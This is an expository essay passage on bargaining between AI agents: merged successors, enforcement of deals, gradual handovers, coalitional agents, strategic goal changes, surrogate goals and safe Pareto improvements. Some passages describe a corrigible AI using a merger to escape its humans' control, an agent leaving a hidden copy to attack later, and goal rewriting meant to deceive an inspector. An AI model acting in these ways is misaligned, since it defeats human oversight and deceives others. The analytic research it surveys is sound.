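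People disagree about how hard it would be for AIs to enforce a deal. One defender of mergers has argued that enforcement is easy once AIs can agree on a division, since they can build a joint successor. Dai thinks that among humans, enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle than bargaining. Universities can enforce a deal that rewards academics for publishing papers, but not one that rewards them for working on the most important problems. Schelling describes a similar difficulty for someone who buys votes in a secret ballot. The buyer can't see how anyone voted, so may have to base payment on who wins the election.

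### A ten-sided die in place of a war

In an example Dai gave in 2019, both sides know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead. A would take over B on nine of the numbers, B would stay independent on the tenth, and each would save $1 trillion.

If nothing binds A, it will attack when the tenth number comes up, provided a 90% chance of conquering B is worth more to it than $1 trillion. B's chance of being taken over is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so agreeing to the die has cut its chance of staying independent from 10% to 1%. B saves money because it pays for a war only one time in ten, but if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion, it will do better to fight at once.

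The figure of 0.99 assumes that B accepts defeat when it loses the roll. If B also fought after losing, every roll would lead to war, and the chance of a takeover would stay at 0.9. An agreement that only one side will honour can therefore leave that side worse off than no agreement.

Compensation has the same flaw. B might agree to let A take over with certainty if A paid B for the 10% chance it was giving up. But once A has taken over, it can seize all of B's property, including the payment. Paying in staples wouldn't help, because A could melt them down for paperclips.

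Schelling discusses other ways to make a promise believable. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. In earlier times, rulers exchanged hostages. Suppose conquering B is worth $20 trillion to A, so that attacking after a lost roll is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion. A could give B a hostage that is worth more than $17 trillion to A. Preferably it would be worth nothing to B, because B might otherwise keep it. B would also have to be able to destroy the hostage before A's army recovered it.

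A merger can solve the problem if the handover comes before the roll, because A then has nothing left to attack with if it loses. Compensation also works, because B's share is now part of the successor's utility function, so the successor has no reason to take it back.

The order also matters for other bargains that produce losers. Ngo objected in 2025 that whoever loses a coin toss has a strong incentive to renege. He objected similarly to a successor that gives all the cake to whichever party takes fewer resources to supply, since the other party will want to leave once it realises it will get no more. In the 2018 experiment on a simulated frozen lake, one party could tell after a single move that it would get nothing. A real owner in that position would have a strong reason to cut the power if they still controlled it.

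### Handing over in small steps

To put the handover first, the parties need a way to complete it without either cheating. They can't rely on shutting down simultaneously, because one could fake it. Electronic commerce has the same problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other simultaneously by exchanging signed digital cards. Either could receive a card and send nothing back, so a third party they both trust has to collect both cards before forwarding them. In a merger, a successor built through secure joint construction can play this role, because both sides know its program.

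The other precaution is to make each transfer small. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other may be tempted not to pay. If they divide their donations into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever risks more than one contribution.

This plan can still fail. Suppose there are exactly 100 contributions. Neither person has a selfish reason to make the hundredth, because no later contribution depends on it. Both can foresee this, so neither has a selfish reason to make the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier contribution, back to the first.

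*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a seller who invests on behalf of a buyer without an enforceable contract. If the seller invests everything at once, the buyer takes the benefit and pays nothing, so the seller won't invest. They can cooperate if the seller invests in instalments and stops as soon as the buyer fails to repay one. There must be no known last instalment. The instalments must also shrink, because the buyer has less to lose as the remaining investment gets smaller.

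In one numerical example, outside events have a 10% chance of ending the relationship after each instalment. The first five instalments are about 20%, 11%, 8%, 5% and 4% of the ideal total investment. Even if the relationship ends after the first instalment, the two sides get 70% of the greatest possible gain. If it ends after the fifth, they get 91%.

The unravelling also stops if neither side would cheat for a very small gain, because they can then make the last step small enough to be safe. Some people may behave this way, but A would cheat even if it gained only one more paperclip.

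Small steps wouldn't be enough if A and B destroyed their weapons in matching stages. When each has one weapon left, a party that keeps its weapon while the other destroys its own faces an unarmed opponent, and that advantage can be decisive.

Transferring the weapons to a working successor avoids this, because the successor grows stronger as the originals grow weaker. The transfer could also meet the 2017 procedure's requirement that any deviation help the other side. The successor could start defending itself after the first transfer and, if either party stops transferring weapons, side with the other.

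Suppose A and B are equally strong, each side's odds of winning a war match its share of the resources, and war destroys a fifth of everything. When each has handed half its resources to the successor, A holds a quarter of the total. If A stops then, it has to fight both B and the successor. It has a 25% chance of winning and making 120 paperclips, so it can expect 30. If it completes the handover, it gets 100.

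But A might instead sabotage one of B's shipments, so that the successor believes B has stopped and sides with A. The number of paperclips A can expect from each kind of cheating depends on how far the handover has gone:

| Share each has handed over | A stops and fights | A frames B and fights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 60 |
| half | 30 | 90 |
| two thirds | 20 | 100 |
| nine tenths | 6 | 114 |

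Neither side ever gains by openly stopping, and stopping at the last step is the worst time to do it, so the plan doesn't unravel from the end backward. But once each side has handed over more than two thirds, A does better by framing B for deviating than by finishing. So the claim that any deviation helps the other side is true only if the successor can tell who deviated.

The successor could instead return both deposits whenever the handover stops. A would then gain nothing by framing B, because a breakdown would lead back to an even war worth 60 paperclips. But refunds also make it easier for A to back out. If A discovers during the handover that it would win a war with probability 0.9, fighting is worth 108 paperclips, so it will reclaim its deposit and attack. If A had to forfeit its deposit to stop, it would have no reason to do so once it had handed over 8%.

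Neither rule covers resources that A never declares. A participant in the 2019 discussion of Dai's views noted that humans can't easily hide after breaking an agreement because they have bodies, while a program can copy itself anywhere. A could hand over everything B knows about, get its 100 paperclips, and leave a hidden copy of itself to wait for a chance to attack. The parties could discourage this by designing the successor to make only staples if it finds such a copy. If a successful attack would yield 120 paperclips and a failed one none, the copy should attack only if it is more than five-sixths sure of winning. But this gives B a motive to plant a fake copy of A before B shuts down.

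### Promises that an owner can cancel

So far A and B have had full control over themselves, but many AI agents act for a person or company that can switch them off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses commitment devices, mechanisms that can enforce a commitment, such as contracts and escrow payments. One possibility is to modify an agent's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) so that it will take the promised action, but Chan and colleagues point out that the agent's user could still shut it down.

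Suppose A's owner retrains A to give B some of A's material next year in return for B's help now. Once B has helped, the owner can shut A down and start an old copy that never made the promise. B therefore needs a promise from the owner, even if it has correctly verified every number in A's network.

Dai's post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* raises a related difficulty for corrigible AIs, which let humans shut down or change them and any successors they create. It seems that such an AI, A, couldn't merge with another, B, that isn't corrigible in the same way. If A's humans can alter the joint successor, they can take away B's share, but if they can't, A has used the merger to escape their control. The two AIs' owners could agree on a switch that works only when both use it, but then the owners would have to negotiate the bargain themselves.

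Parties can also put the commitment outside the agent. Chan and colleagues consider smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. An agent could use one to promise a payment under certain conditions, and the other side could check the terms. This works less well when the conditions concern the physical world. A contract to pay B for every staple A makes needs a reliable count of the staples.

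*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes computing hardware that could enforce a set of rules on its user for a fixed period. The user couldn't cancel the rules, and the hardware could prove to others that they were in force. Each party could make its commitment conditional on the other's. They could also promise to renew well before the period ends. With one-year commitments due for renewal three months before they expire, B would have three months to prepare if A didn't renew.

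*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) puts a check between an agent and the system it wants to use. Before an operation can run, the agent must supply a proof that the operation respects the agreed constraints in every case the contract's model allows. A computer checks the proof, so the parties don't need to inspect or trust each other's agents. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent that commits by showing its source code may be able to change the code after the inspection. Checking a proof before the operation runs avoids this weakness.

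External controls of this kind can stop an agent from doing something, but they can't make an owner keep the agent running. They therefore suit a promise not to attack during the handover better than a promise to keep making staples for B. They also bind A only if A has to use the controlled system, so A could avoid them by building a secret factory with its own computers.

### Keeping some power

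Ngo proposes instead that the parties keep some separate power and accept some waste, as democracies do. His example is a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If they don't talk first, their choices may conflict, so the couple ends up inside the Pareto frontier, but neither trusts the other enough to let them decide everything.

The result is what Ngo calls a coalitional agent, whose parts keep their own interests and some of their own power. The parts agree on a decision procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities is not incentive-compatible if the parts can lie about their utilities.

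The best-known example is a rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose A divides the two-region territory into two parcels and B picks one. If A knows nothing about what B wants, it can guarantee itself 75 paperclips by making both parcels worth that much. B is also sure of at least 75 staples, because one of the parcels must be worth at least half of the possible 150. The simplest cut divides both regions evenly and gives A 75 paperclips and B 75 staples, whereas a merger would have given them 100 each.

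If A does know what B wants, it can do better by offering B slightly more than three quarters of region 2 and keeping everything else. B takes the offer and makes about 75 staples, while A makes about 112 paperclips. This outcome is on the frontier, but it gives almost the whole gain to the side that cuts.

In either case, A could still invade B's parcel the next day. An incentive-compatible rule gives the parties a reason to take part honestly, but not necessarily to respect the result. To give each other that reason, both must spend resources maintaining enough power to make an invasion unprofitable.

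Ngo lists several other simple procedures. The parties can divide up the types of decision between them, take turns at random, vote between two options, or let one party choose another to decide. These rules have the advantage of also covering problems the parties didn't foresee when they bargained.

For a more complete agent, Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of decision-making:

- A prediction market combines the parts' beliefs. Suppose a share pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents. A part that thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 20 cents by buying, but would expect to lose 20 cents if it pushed the price up to 90 cents and bought there. It therefore has a reason to bet according to its real beliefs.
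- An auction selects plans. The parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it produces. A part that expects a reward of 8 won't bid 10, because winning would cost it 2.
- A vote settles which values the agent should use to judge its plans. Values can't be checked against events as predictions can, so a market wouldn't work. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of being selected equals its share of the vote.

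These mechanisms encourage honesty only up to a point. One reader objected that a part might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. Ngo acknowledges that a random ballot is vulnerable to threats when voters can bargain, because they have an incentive to start from extreme positions and demand concessions for moderating them.

The random ballot also brings back the problem of broken promises. Suppose A and B each have half the votes. If each votes for its own product, each has an even chance of getting 150 and expects 75. They would do better if both voted for the compromise that gives them 100 each, but either can promise to do so and then vote for its own product. Their expected results are as follows, with A's first:

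| | B votes for the compromise | B votes for staples |
|---|---|---|
| A votes for the compromise | 100, 100 | 50, 125 |
| A votes for paperclips | 125, 50 | 75, 75 |

Whatever B does, A gains 25 by voting for paperclips, and B is in the same position. If they vote every year, fear of losing later cooperation can keep both sides to the deal. A side that cheats gains 25 once and then loses 25 every year after, so neither will cheat if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. This works only if they can see each other's votes and don't know which vote will be the last. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players.

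Ngo hopes that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often choose some combination of markets, auctions and votes. He sees support for this in Critch's result that parties with different beliefs should bet their influence on their predictions. But he describes the work as vague and tentative, and has no proof that the parties would choose these mechanisms.

### Whether a full merger would do better

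The main objection to coalitional agents is the argument from the frontier. If A and B settle for 75 each when a full merger would give them 100 each, they should merge. They may also have to compete with a merged pair, which would produce a third more every year from the same territory and could use the surplus to buy out or overrun the coalition. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's proposal suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other when both agree. AIs that could do this would not need a second-best voting system.

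If Ngo is right that agents can't build every merger they can describe, the parties have to compare the coalition with a merger they can complete. Suppose A expects 100 from a merger that succeeds and nothing from one in which B cheats. A should then prefer a coalition that guarantees it 75 if it thinks the merger has less than a 75% chance of succeeding. Better methods of verification and handover would raise that chance, so the case for keeping separate power is strongest for agents whose methods are poor.

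Keeping power separate can also protect the parties from outsiders. Ngo imagines that one of Alice's allies offers to sell pies to Alice and Bob more cheaply if Alice gets to eat them. A successor that gives equal weight to Alice's and Bob's utilities might then spend Bob's money on food for Alice. If Bob still had a say in each purchase, he could refuse or demand something in return.

Another critic argued that a single agent can choose to listen to others and do whatever their coalition would endorse, so there is no need to build an agent out of parts. The agent picks a calculation that represents the coalition's decision and commits to acting on the result before knowing it. Ngo replied that this is like removing companies from economics because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. It is easier to understand a company by looking at the policies that apply to all its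 staff than by tracing every promise between two people. The critic answered that companies may be useful to study, but that doesn't mean only companies can act as agents.

The critic is probably right that a single agent could make the same decisions as a coalition. But if A only chooses to listen to B, it can stop when a decision goes against it, unless B has kept enough power to make A worse off for doing so. If A and B build a successor together, they can make listening part of its program. The successor could hold votes between models of its two makers whenever it met a problem they hadn't foreseen. This would give them much of the flexibility Ngo wants without either keeping power to use against the other, but only if they can first complete the handover.

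## Can an agent gain by changing its own goals before it bargains?

If A rebuilds itself through secure joint construction, B learns what A will want from then on, but not what A wanted before. Ngo pointed out to Dai that A could exploit this. Suppose A demands extra cake, falsely claiming that it gets furious when it has none. A can then rebuild itself, with B watching, as an agent that really does get furious without cake. The new A passes inspection, and B may conclude that the original claim was true.

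Dai replied that the bargain should depend on each agent's original goals, not on the goals it reports or even those it verifiably has now. The two sides would have to establish these original goals, perhaps from records of how their makers trained them. Dai thought that a superintelligent AI could probably guess another's original goals quite well from its knowledge of history and from simulations. Ngo doubted this, because an agent that gets better at detecting deception usually faces rivals that have got better at deceiving. B could study how A behaved when it was less capable, but with AIs, as with people, it is hard to tell a sincere change from a growing skill at hiding one's aims.

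### What the change can win

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a dollar, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Alice's utility is the amount she receives. Bob's is the square root of the amount he receives, so each extra cent matters less to him than the one before. If Alice gets *x*, Nash's rule maximises

*x* × √(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* is 2/3. Bob gets only a third of the dollar because he is more anxious than Alice to avoid ending up with nothing.

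If Bob first rewrites himself to value money as Alice does, the rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*) and each of them gets half. Bob's old utility function assigns 0.71 to half a dollar and 0.58 to the third he would otherwise get, so the old Bob has a good reason to make the change.

Bob can easily change his utility function too much. If he made his utility the square of what he receives, he would enjoy gambling, and Nash's rule would select a coin toss for the whole dollar. That toss is worth only 0.5 by his old utility function, less than he would have got without the change. The more moderate change to linear utility is also risky, because it would make him indifferent between half the dollar and the coin toss. He might then accept a toss that his old self would have refused, so he needs to make the even split part of the deal.

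The advantage also disappears if both sides seek it. If Alice and Bob both start with square-root utilities, they split the dollar evenly. If only one switches to linear utility, that agent gets two thirds. Both therefore have a reason to switch, and when both do, they split the dollar evenly again but have goals that neither wanted.

Anger works differently, because its effect depends on what it is directed at. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear utilities, and Bob makes himself so miserable about failed talks that a breakdown feels like losing 50 cents. This worsens his fallback, so Nash's rule gives him only 25 cents. To gain, he has to direct his anger at low offers. If he comes to prefer no deal to any share below 60 cents, and values a deal by how far it exceeds that amount, he gets 80 cents. But if Alice does the same, no split can satisfy them both, and they get nothing.

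Dai's rule would remove Bob's incentive to change his goals, since the bargain would be based on the goals he started with. However, an AI's makers can give it advantageous goals from the beginning. The AI then reports its original goals, and its history contains no change to detect.

### Separate successors with distorted goals

Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades. Schelling observed in 1960 that people may do better by leaving a decision to an agent whose preferences differ from their own. Suppose an established firm earns 20 alone, 8 if it makes room for a newcomer, and 3 if it starts a price war, which would also ruin the newcomer. Once the newcomer enters, an owner who wants profit will make room for it, and the newcomer enters because it expects this. But if the owner visibly hands control to managers who care about market share above all, they will start a price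 war, so the newcomer stays out and the firm earns 20.

In 1985, the economist John Vickers examined what happens when rival owners all choose managers with this in mind. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) analysed the contracts such owners would write.

Suppose two firms make the same product, and its price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 10 minus their total output. If each maximises its own profit, each makes 3⅓ units and earns 11.1. Now let each owner hand control to a manager who values profit plus a fixed bonus for every unit sold, and let both managers know each other's goals. A manager with a bonus makes more units, and the rival's manager responds by making fewer. Each owner does best with a bonus equal to

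(10 − the rival's bonus) / 4,

so both settle on a bonus of 2. Each firm then makes 4 units and earns only 8. The table gives the two firms' profits, with firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2's manager values profit | Firm 2's manager has a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager values profit | 11.1, 11.1 | 7.1, 12.4 |
| Firm 1's manager has a bonus of 2 | 12.4, 7.1 | 8, 8 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by distorting its manager's goals, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither did. A single manager who ran both firms for their joint profit would earn 12.5 for each owner, though customers would lose because total output would fall from 8 units to 5. Similarly, two AIs that each build a tougher successor can end up worse off than if they had acted for themselves, while a joint successor leaves both better off.

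The distortion works only if the rival believes it will last. Once firm 2 is making 4 units, firm 1's owner could secretly tell its manager to go back to maximising profit. Firm 1 would then make 3 units and earn 9 instead of 8. A rival who expects this has no reason to cut output in response to the bonus. An AI that has really changed its goals won't want to change them back, so it can use this strategy more effectively than a human owner.

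The result reverses if the firms compete on price instead of quantity. Suppose the products are similar but not identical, and cost nothing to make. Each firm sells 33 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both firms maximise profit, each charges 11 and earns 242. But if each owner can choose its manager's goals, both will choose managers who act as though every unit cost 1.5 to make. Each manager then charges 12 and earns 252, because a firm that charges more leads its rival to charge more too. A joint manager would charge 16.5 and earn about 272 for each owner. Sklivas found that, in general, delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more competitively, and firms that compete on price behave more like a cartel.

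Under quantity competition, Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' goals less when costs are uncertain and more when the firms' costs are correlated. In Fanti, Gori and Sodini's *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, managers bargain with owners over their contracts. Depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the products are, both owners may keep to profit maximisation, which removes the dilemma.

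These markets are examples of a much more general result. In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of distortion benefits the player. A small distortion does little direct harm to the player's payoff, so the other players' reactions can more than make up for it. Suppose firm 1's manager has a bonus of 0.3 and firm 2's has none. Firm 1 then makes 0.2 units more than is best for it. If firm 2 did not react, this would reduce firm 1's profit by only 0.04, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. But firm 2 cuts its output by 0.1, which raises firm 1's profit by 0.35.

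Evolution, or any other process that favours agents with the highest real payoffs, therefore won't generally produce agents that simply want those payoffs. This argument only works if others notice the distorted goals at least sometimes. That is a problem for mergers, because an inspection good enough to make a merger safe also increases the gain from changing one's goals beforehand.

### Limiting how agents may rewrite themselves

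An agent can also change how it responds to others without changing what it wants. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) asked what would happen if every player could replace itself with any program that reads the other players' programs. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player can add either 1 to its own utility or 3 to the other's, two CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, get 3 each, but two programs that always take the 1 are also in equilibrium.

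To rule out that pair, Kosoy assumes that players occasionally make mistakes. Each player chooses an option with a probability proportional to

exp(*U*/*T*),

where *U* is the option's expected utility and *T* is a "temperature" that measures how error-prone the player is. At a low temperature the player nearly always picks the best option, and costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. An equilibrium counts only if play can approach it as the temperature falls to zero. Two programs that always keep seem to fail this test. Other programs do just as well against them and better against the programs that someone might submit by mistake.

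However, some bad equilibria survive. For example, a program might give to an exact copy of itself 10% of the time and always keep against anything else. Two copies get only 1.2 each, but a player that switches to a more generous program gets at most 1. Kosoy interprets this program as an endless series of threats, which punishes anyone who doesn't give exactly 10% of the time, anyone who fails to make that threat, anyone who fails to punish those who don't make it, and so on.

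Kosoy cuts off the tower by limiting the programs that players may adopt. At the lowest level, a player picks an action. At the next level, it picks a rule for responding to the other player's action, and at least one action must be a possible response to anything the other player does. Kosoy expects only one rule to survive in the prisoner's dilemma. It always responds to giving by giving, and responds to keeping by keeping, except for a tiny probability of giving. If two players with this rule begin by keeping, their occasional giving eventually leads both to give at once, and from then on they always give.

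If this result holds, a limit on self-modification would give both players more than complete freedom does. But Kosoy presented it as a belief, without a proof, and left open whether the outcome is efficient in other games. The rule is also no longer an equilibrium if the players would do better on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by always giving. And someone must enforce the limit, since either player might gain by escaping it.

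### Giving threats a harmless target

The distorted goals in the quantity game help one side at the other's expense, but an agent can also change its goals to protect itself without making the other side worse off. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposed that an agent adopt an extra goal that it doesn't originally care about, in the hope that others will threaten this goal instead of something it values. Oesterheld had suggested this a year earlier in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between AIs, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

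*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob lets an AI run his business. Alice tells the AI that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have made his AI beforehand to dislike Alice burning $100 as much as it dislikes the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the $100 instead, and the AI is just as likely to give in. But if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. If the advertisements would cost him $500 in business, and Alice carries out the one threat in five that the AI refuses, the change saves him an average of $100 per threat.

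A surrogate goal avoids the problems with two alternatives. Bob could instead make his AI refuse all threats, but Alice would then lose her chance of getting what she wants, so she might fight the change or ignore it. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but to set the price he would need to estimate how the dispute would otherwise end.

The new goal works only if Alice believes that the AI really has it. Carrying out the new threat must also leave her no worse off than carrying out the old one, or she will prefer the old one. If the AI minds both threats equally and carrying out either would leave Alice equally well off, she is indifferent and may attack Bob's reputation anyway. Bob can give her a reason to switch by making the AI slightly more willing to give in to the new threat, or slightly less willing to give in to the old one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*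 points out that private information makes this harder to get right, because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models this kind of goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was as likely to give in to the second as it had originally been to give in to the first. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Training the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, the model first decides whether it faces a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and a fresh copy of the model responds, seeing only the rewritten threat. This copy can't reason that nobody would get hurt, which might otherwise make it refuse more often.

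The researchers also tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, and training changed it by about 9%. These results show that a model can adopt a surrogate goal without behaving very differently when there is no threat. However, the models were at least two years old when the paper appeared, and each could only give in or refuse. The experiments also didn't test whether Alice could verify the goal.

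### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned this into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, find oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

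The countries can give their commissions different instructions. They tell them not to raise armies, and to regard a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as a war. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | With armies | Without armies, by the commissions' new goals | Without armies, for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
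| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that choices that would have started a war now give each country 1 instead of −3. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. They then clash one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

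Neither country has to know how often its commission would make demands. This matters because each side may be too optimistic to accept an ordinary compromise. If each country is sure that the other will yield, it expects 2 and will reject an even split worth 1. But both can accept the new instructions, which are certain to leave each country at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change with this guarantee for every party a safe Pareto improvement.

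The argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the units of utility. Each country must also tell its commission to play the new game if the other country has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Unlike the owners of the two firms, neither country can then gain by secretly returning to its original goals, provided each can verify the other's instructions.

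Requiring safety rules out some bargains that would be better on average. Suppose one of two players usually ends up with 4 and the other with 0, with each equally likely to get the 4, and they could instead have 3 each. Both would expect to gain from a fixed agreement to do that. But the agreement isn't safe, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1.

The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. If one version lets Aliceland take the desert whenever both make demands, Aliceland will prefer it and Bobbesia won't. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes. The accommodating country still gains if that improvement eliminates the war, but it will often get the smaller share of the benefit.

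A more serious gap is that the theory shows the new instructions are better than only one alternative, which is telling the commissions to pursue the countries' real interests. It doesn't show that they are better than other instructions a country might have given, such as always to demand the desert. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) avoid relying on one particular starting point by adding a second stage, which they call renegotiation. Each side submits whatever program it would have chosen anyway, with a clause that applies only if the programs would end in conflict. The clause proposes a less destructive outcome, which the programs accept if both sides propose the same one.

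A and B could use this method to negotiate their successor's goals. Suppose each submits a program that tries to seize power if the other rejects its demands. With renegotiation clauses, they could agree to simulate the war and accept the result. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each side would choose to include such a clause, and under which neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. One condition is that a side shouldn't expect its offer to renegotiate to make opponents who refuse renegotiation bargain harder.

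Later work has varied the kinds of promise the parties can make. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on promises that others can check afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to an outsider who decides which game others will play but can't predict which of several equilibria they will reach.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments and bets with outsiders. In their game of chicken, each player gets −9 if neither swerves, and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The players write down their moves and reveal them together, but don't carry them out. If both have written "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 and pay an outsider 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as in a real crash. The outsider pays in advance for the chance of receiving the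 24. If each player dares one time in six, that chance is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players share this money however the game ends. The crash never happens, and the players have the same incentives to swerve as before. Two blocs that controlled everything would have no outsider to sell to, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that two separate pairs of players could exchange such contracts.

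In 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player, payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because money can move the gains from either player to the other.

### The danger of committing first

All these methods require agents that can bind themselves or their successors, and that ability can also cause conflict. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

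Suppose the resource is worth 100, a conflict leaves each AI with 20, and two AIs that both wait will split the resource evenly. If A commits to demanding 60 and B learns of it in time, B does best to accept 40. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits a third of the time, so both commit and end up in conflict one time in nine. Each AI gets 46.7 on average, instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

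The pressure to be first also discourages careful thought. If B investigates before it commits, it may discover that A has already committed, and then B can only concede or fight. So B may prefer to commit before it knows much about A. An agent that commits hastily is more likely to demand too much, or to leave out an exception that would have allowed a safe improvement later.

One reader of CLR's agenda replied that intelligent agents would solve this by refusing unfair demands in a way that makes such demands unprofitable, so nobody would make them. The agenda's author answered that this works only if the other side knows about the refusal before it commits to a demand. If A commits while it still expects B to yield, and B refuses on principle, the result is a conflict that neither wanted.

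Making conflict less destructive doesn't necessarily help, because it can tempt both sides to take more risks. Suppose the two AIs find a way to fight that leaves each with 35 instead of 20. If each still commits a third of the time, each expects 48.3. But if they adjust to the smaller loss, each will commit two thirds of the time. They will then clash four times in nine, and each will expect only 43.3, which is less than when conflict was more destructive.

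For this reason, CLR examines two conditions that a party might insist on before it accepts a safe improvement. The first is that the other side demands no more than it would have if this party had refused to take part. The second, stricter condition is that the other side demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that this party would refuse. Suppose an AI expects its opponent to take part and demands 60%. It would demand the same if the opponent unexpectedly refused, but only 50% if it had expected the refusal. This AI meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

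The stricter condition would make timing important. If Bob's AI adopts its surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, it has a reason to be cautious, because it would lose something if Alice burned her money. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect Bob, it can be greedy, and Alice has less reason to cooperate. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining.

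Waiting to adopt a surrogate goal has its own risks. In CLR's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, but this weakens a useful safeguard because the developers would have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applies.

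The parties can avoid a race to commit if they make their commitments in stages and check each one before making the next. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a version based on disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options. One AI might rule out demands above 90%, wait for the other to do the same, then rule out demands above 80%, and so on. This way, neither has to commit without knowing what the other has already committed to. But it works only if neither side has a reason to stop partway, and for some games no such sequence of steps exists.

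## Can agents without explicit utility functions strike such bargains?

A and B could add up their goals because each goal was a formula, a count of paperclips or of staples. Most real agents have no such formula. A neural network's goals, if it has any, are spread among billions of numbers that come from training. People and states don't keep lists of scored outcomes. In the 2019 discussion of Dai's views, one participant objected that even an AI that behaves as though it maximises a utility function may encode it in a form that is hard to write down.

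Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of options records what someone chooses but not why. A person who puts career ahead of relationships produces the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. A successor built from that ranking might keep putting career first long after the pressure had stopped. Another participant in 2019 doubted that people could even check a merger, arguing that someone who received a perfect average of their own tribe's wishes and their enemies' wouldn't recognise their own half of it. They would probably reject a fair deal, because people tend to imagine their opponents as more foreign than they really are.

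### Merging without a formula

Dai replied that the AIs needn't turn their goals into formulas. If A can isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, the successor can use that part as it is. It would score each possible outcome with A's evaluator and B's, and look for the outcome with the highest weighted average. Nobody has to understand how the evaluators work for this, but Dai thought the parties would probably have to look inside them to bargain over the weights. Equal weights mean little unless the two scales are comparable, as with paperclips counted singly or in boxes.

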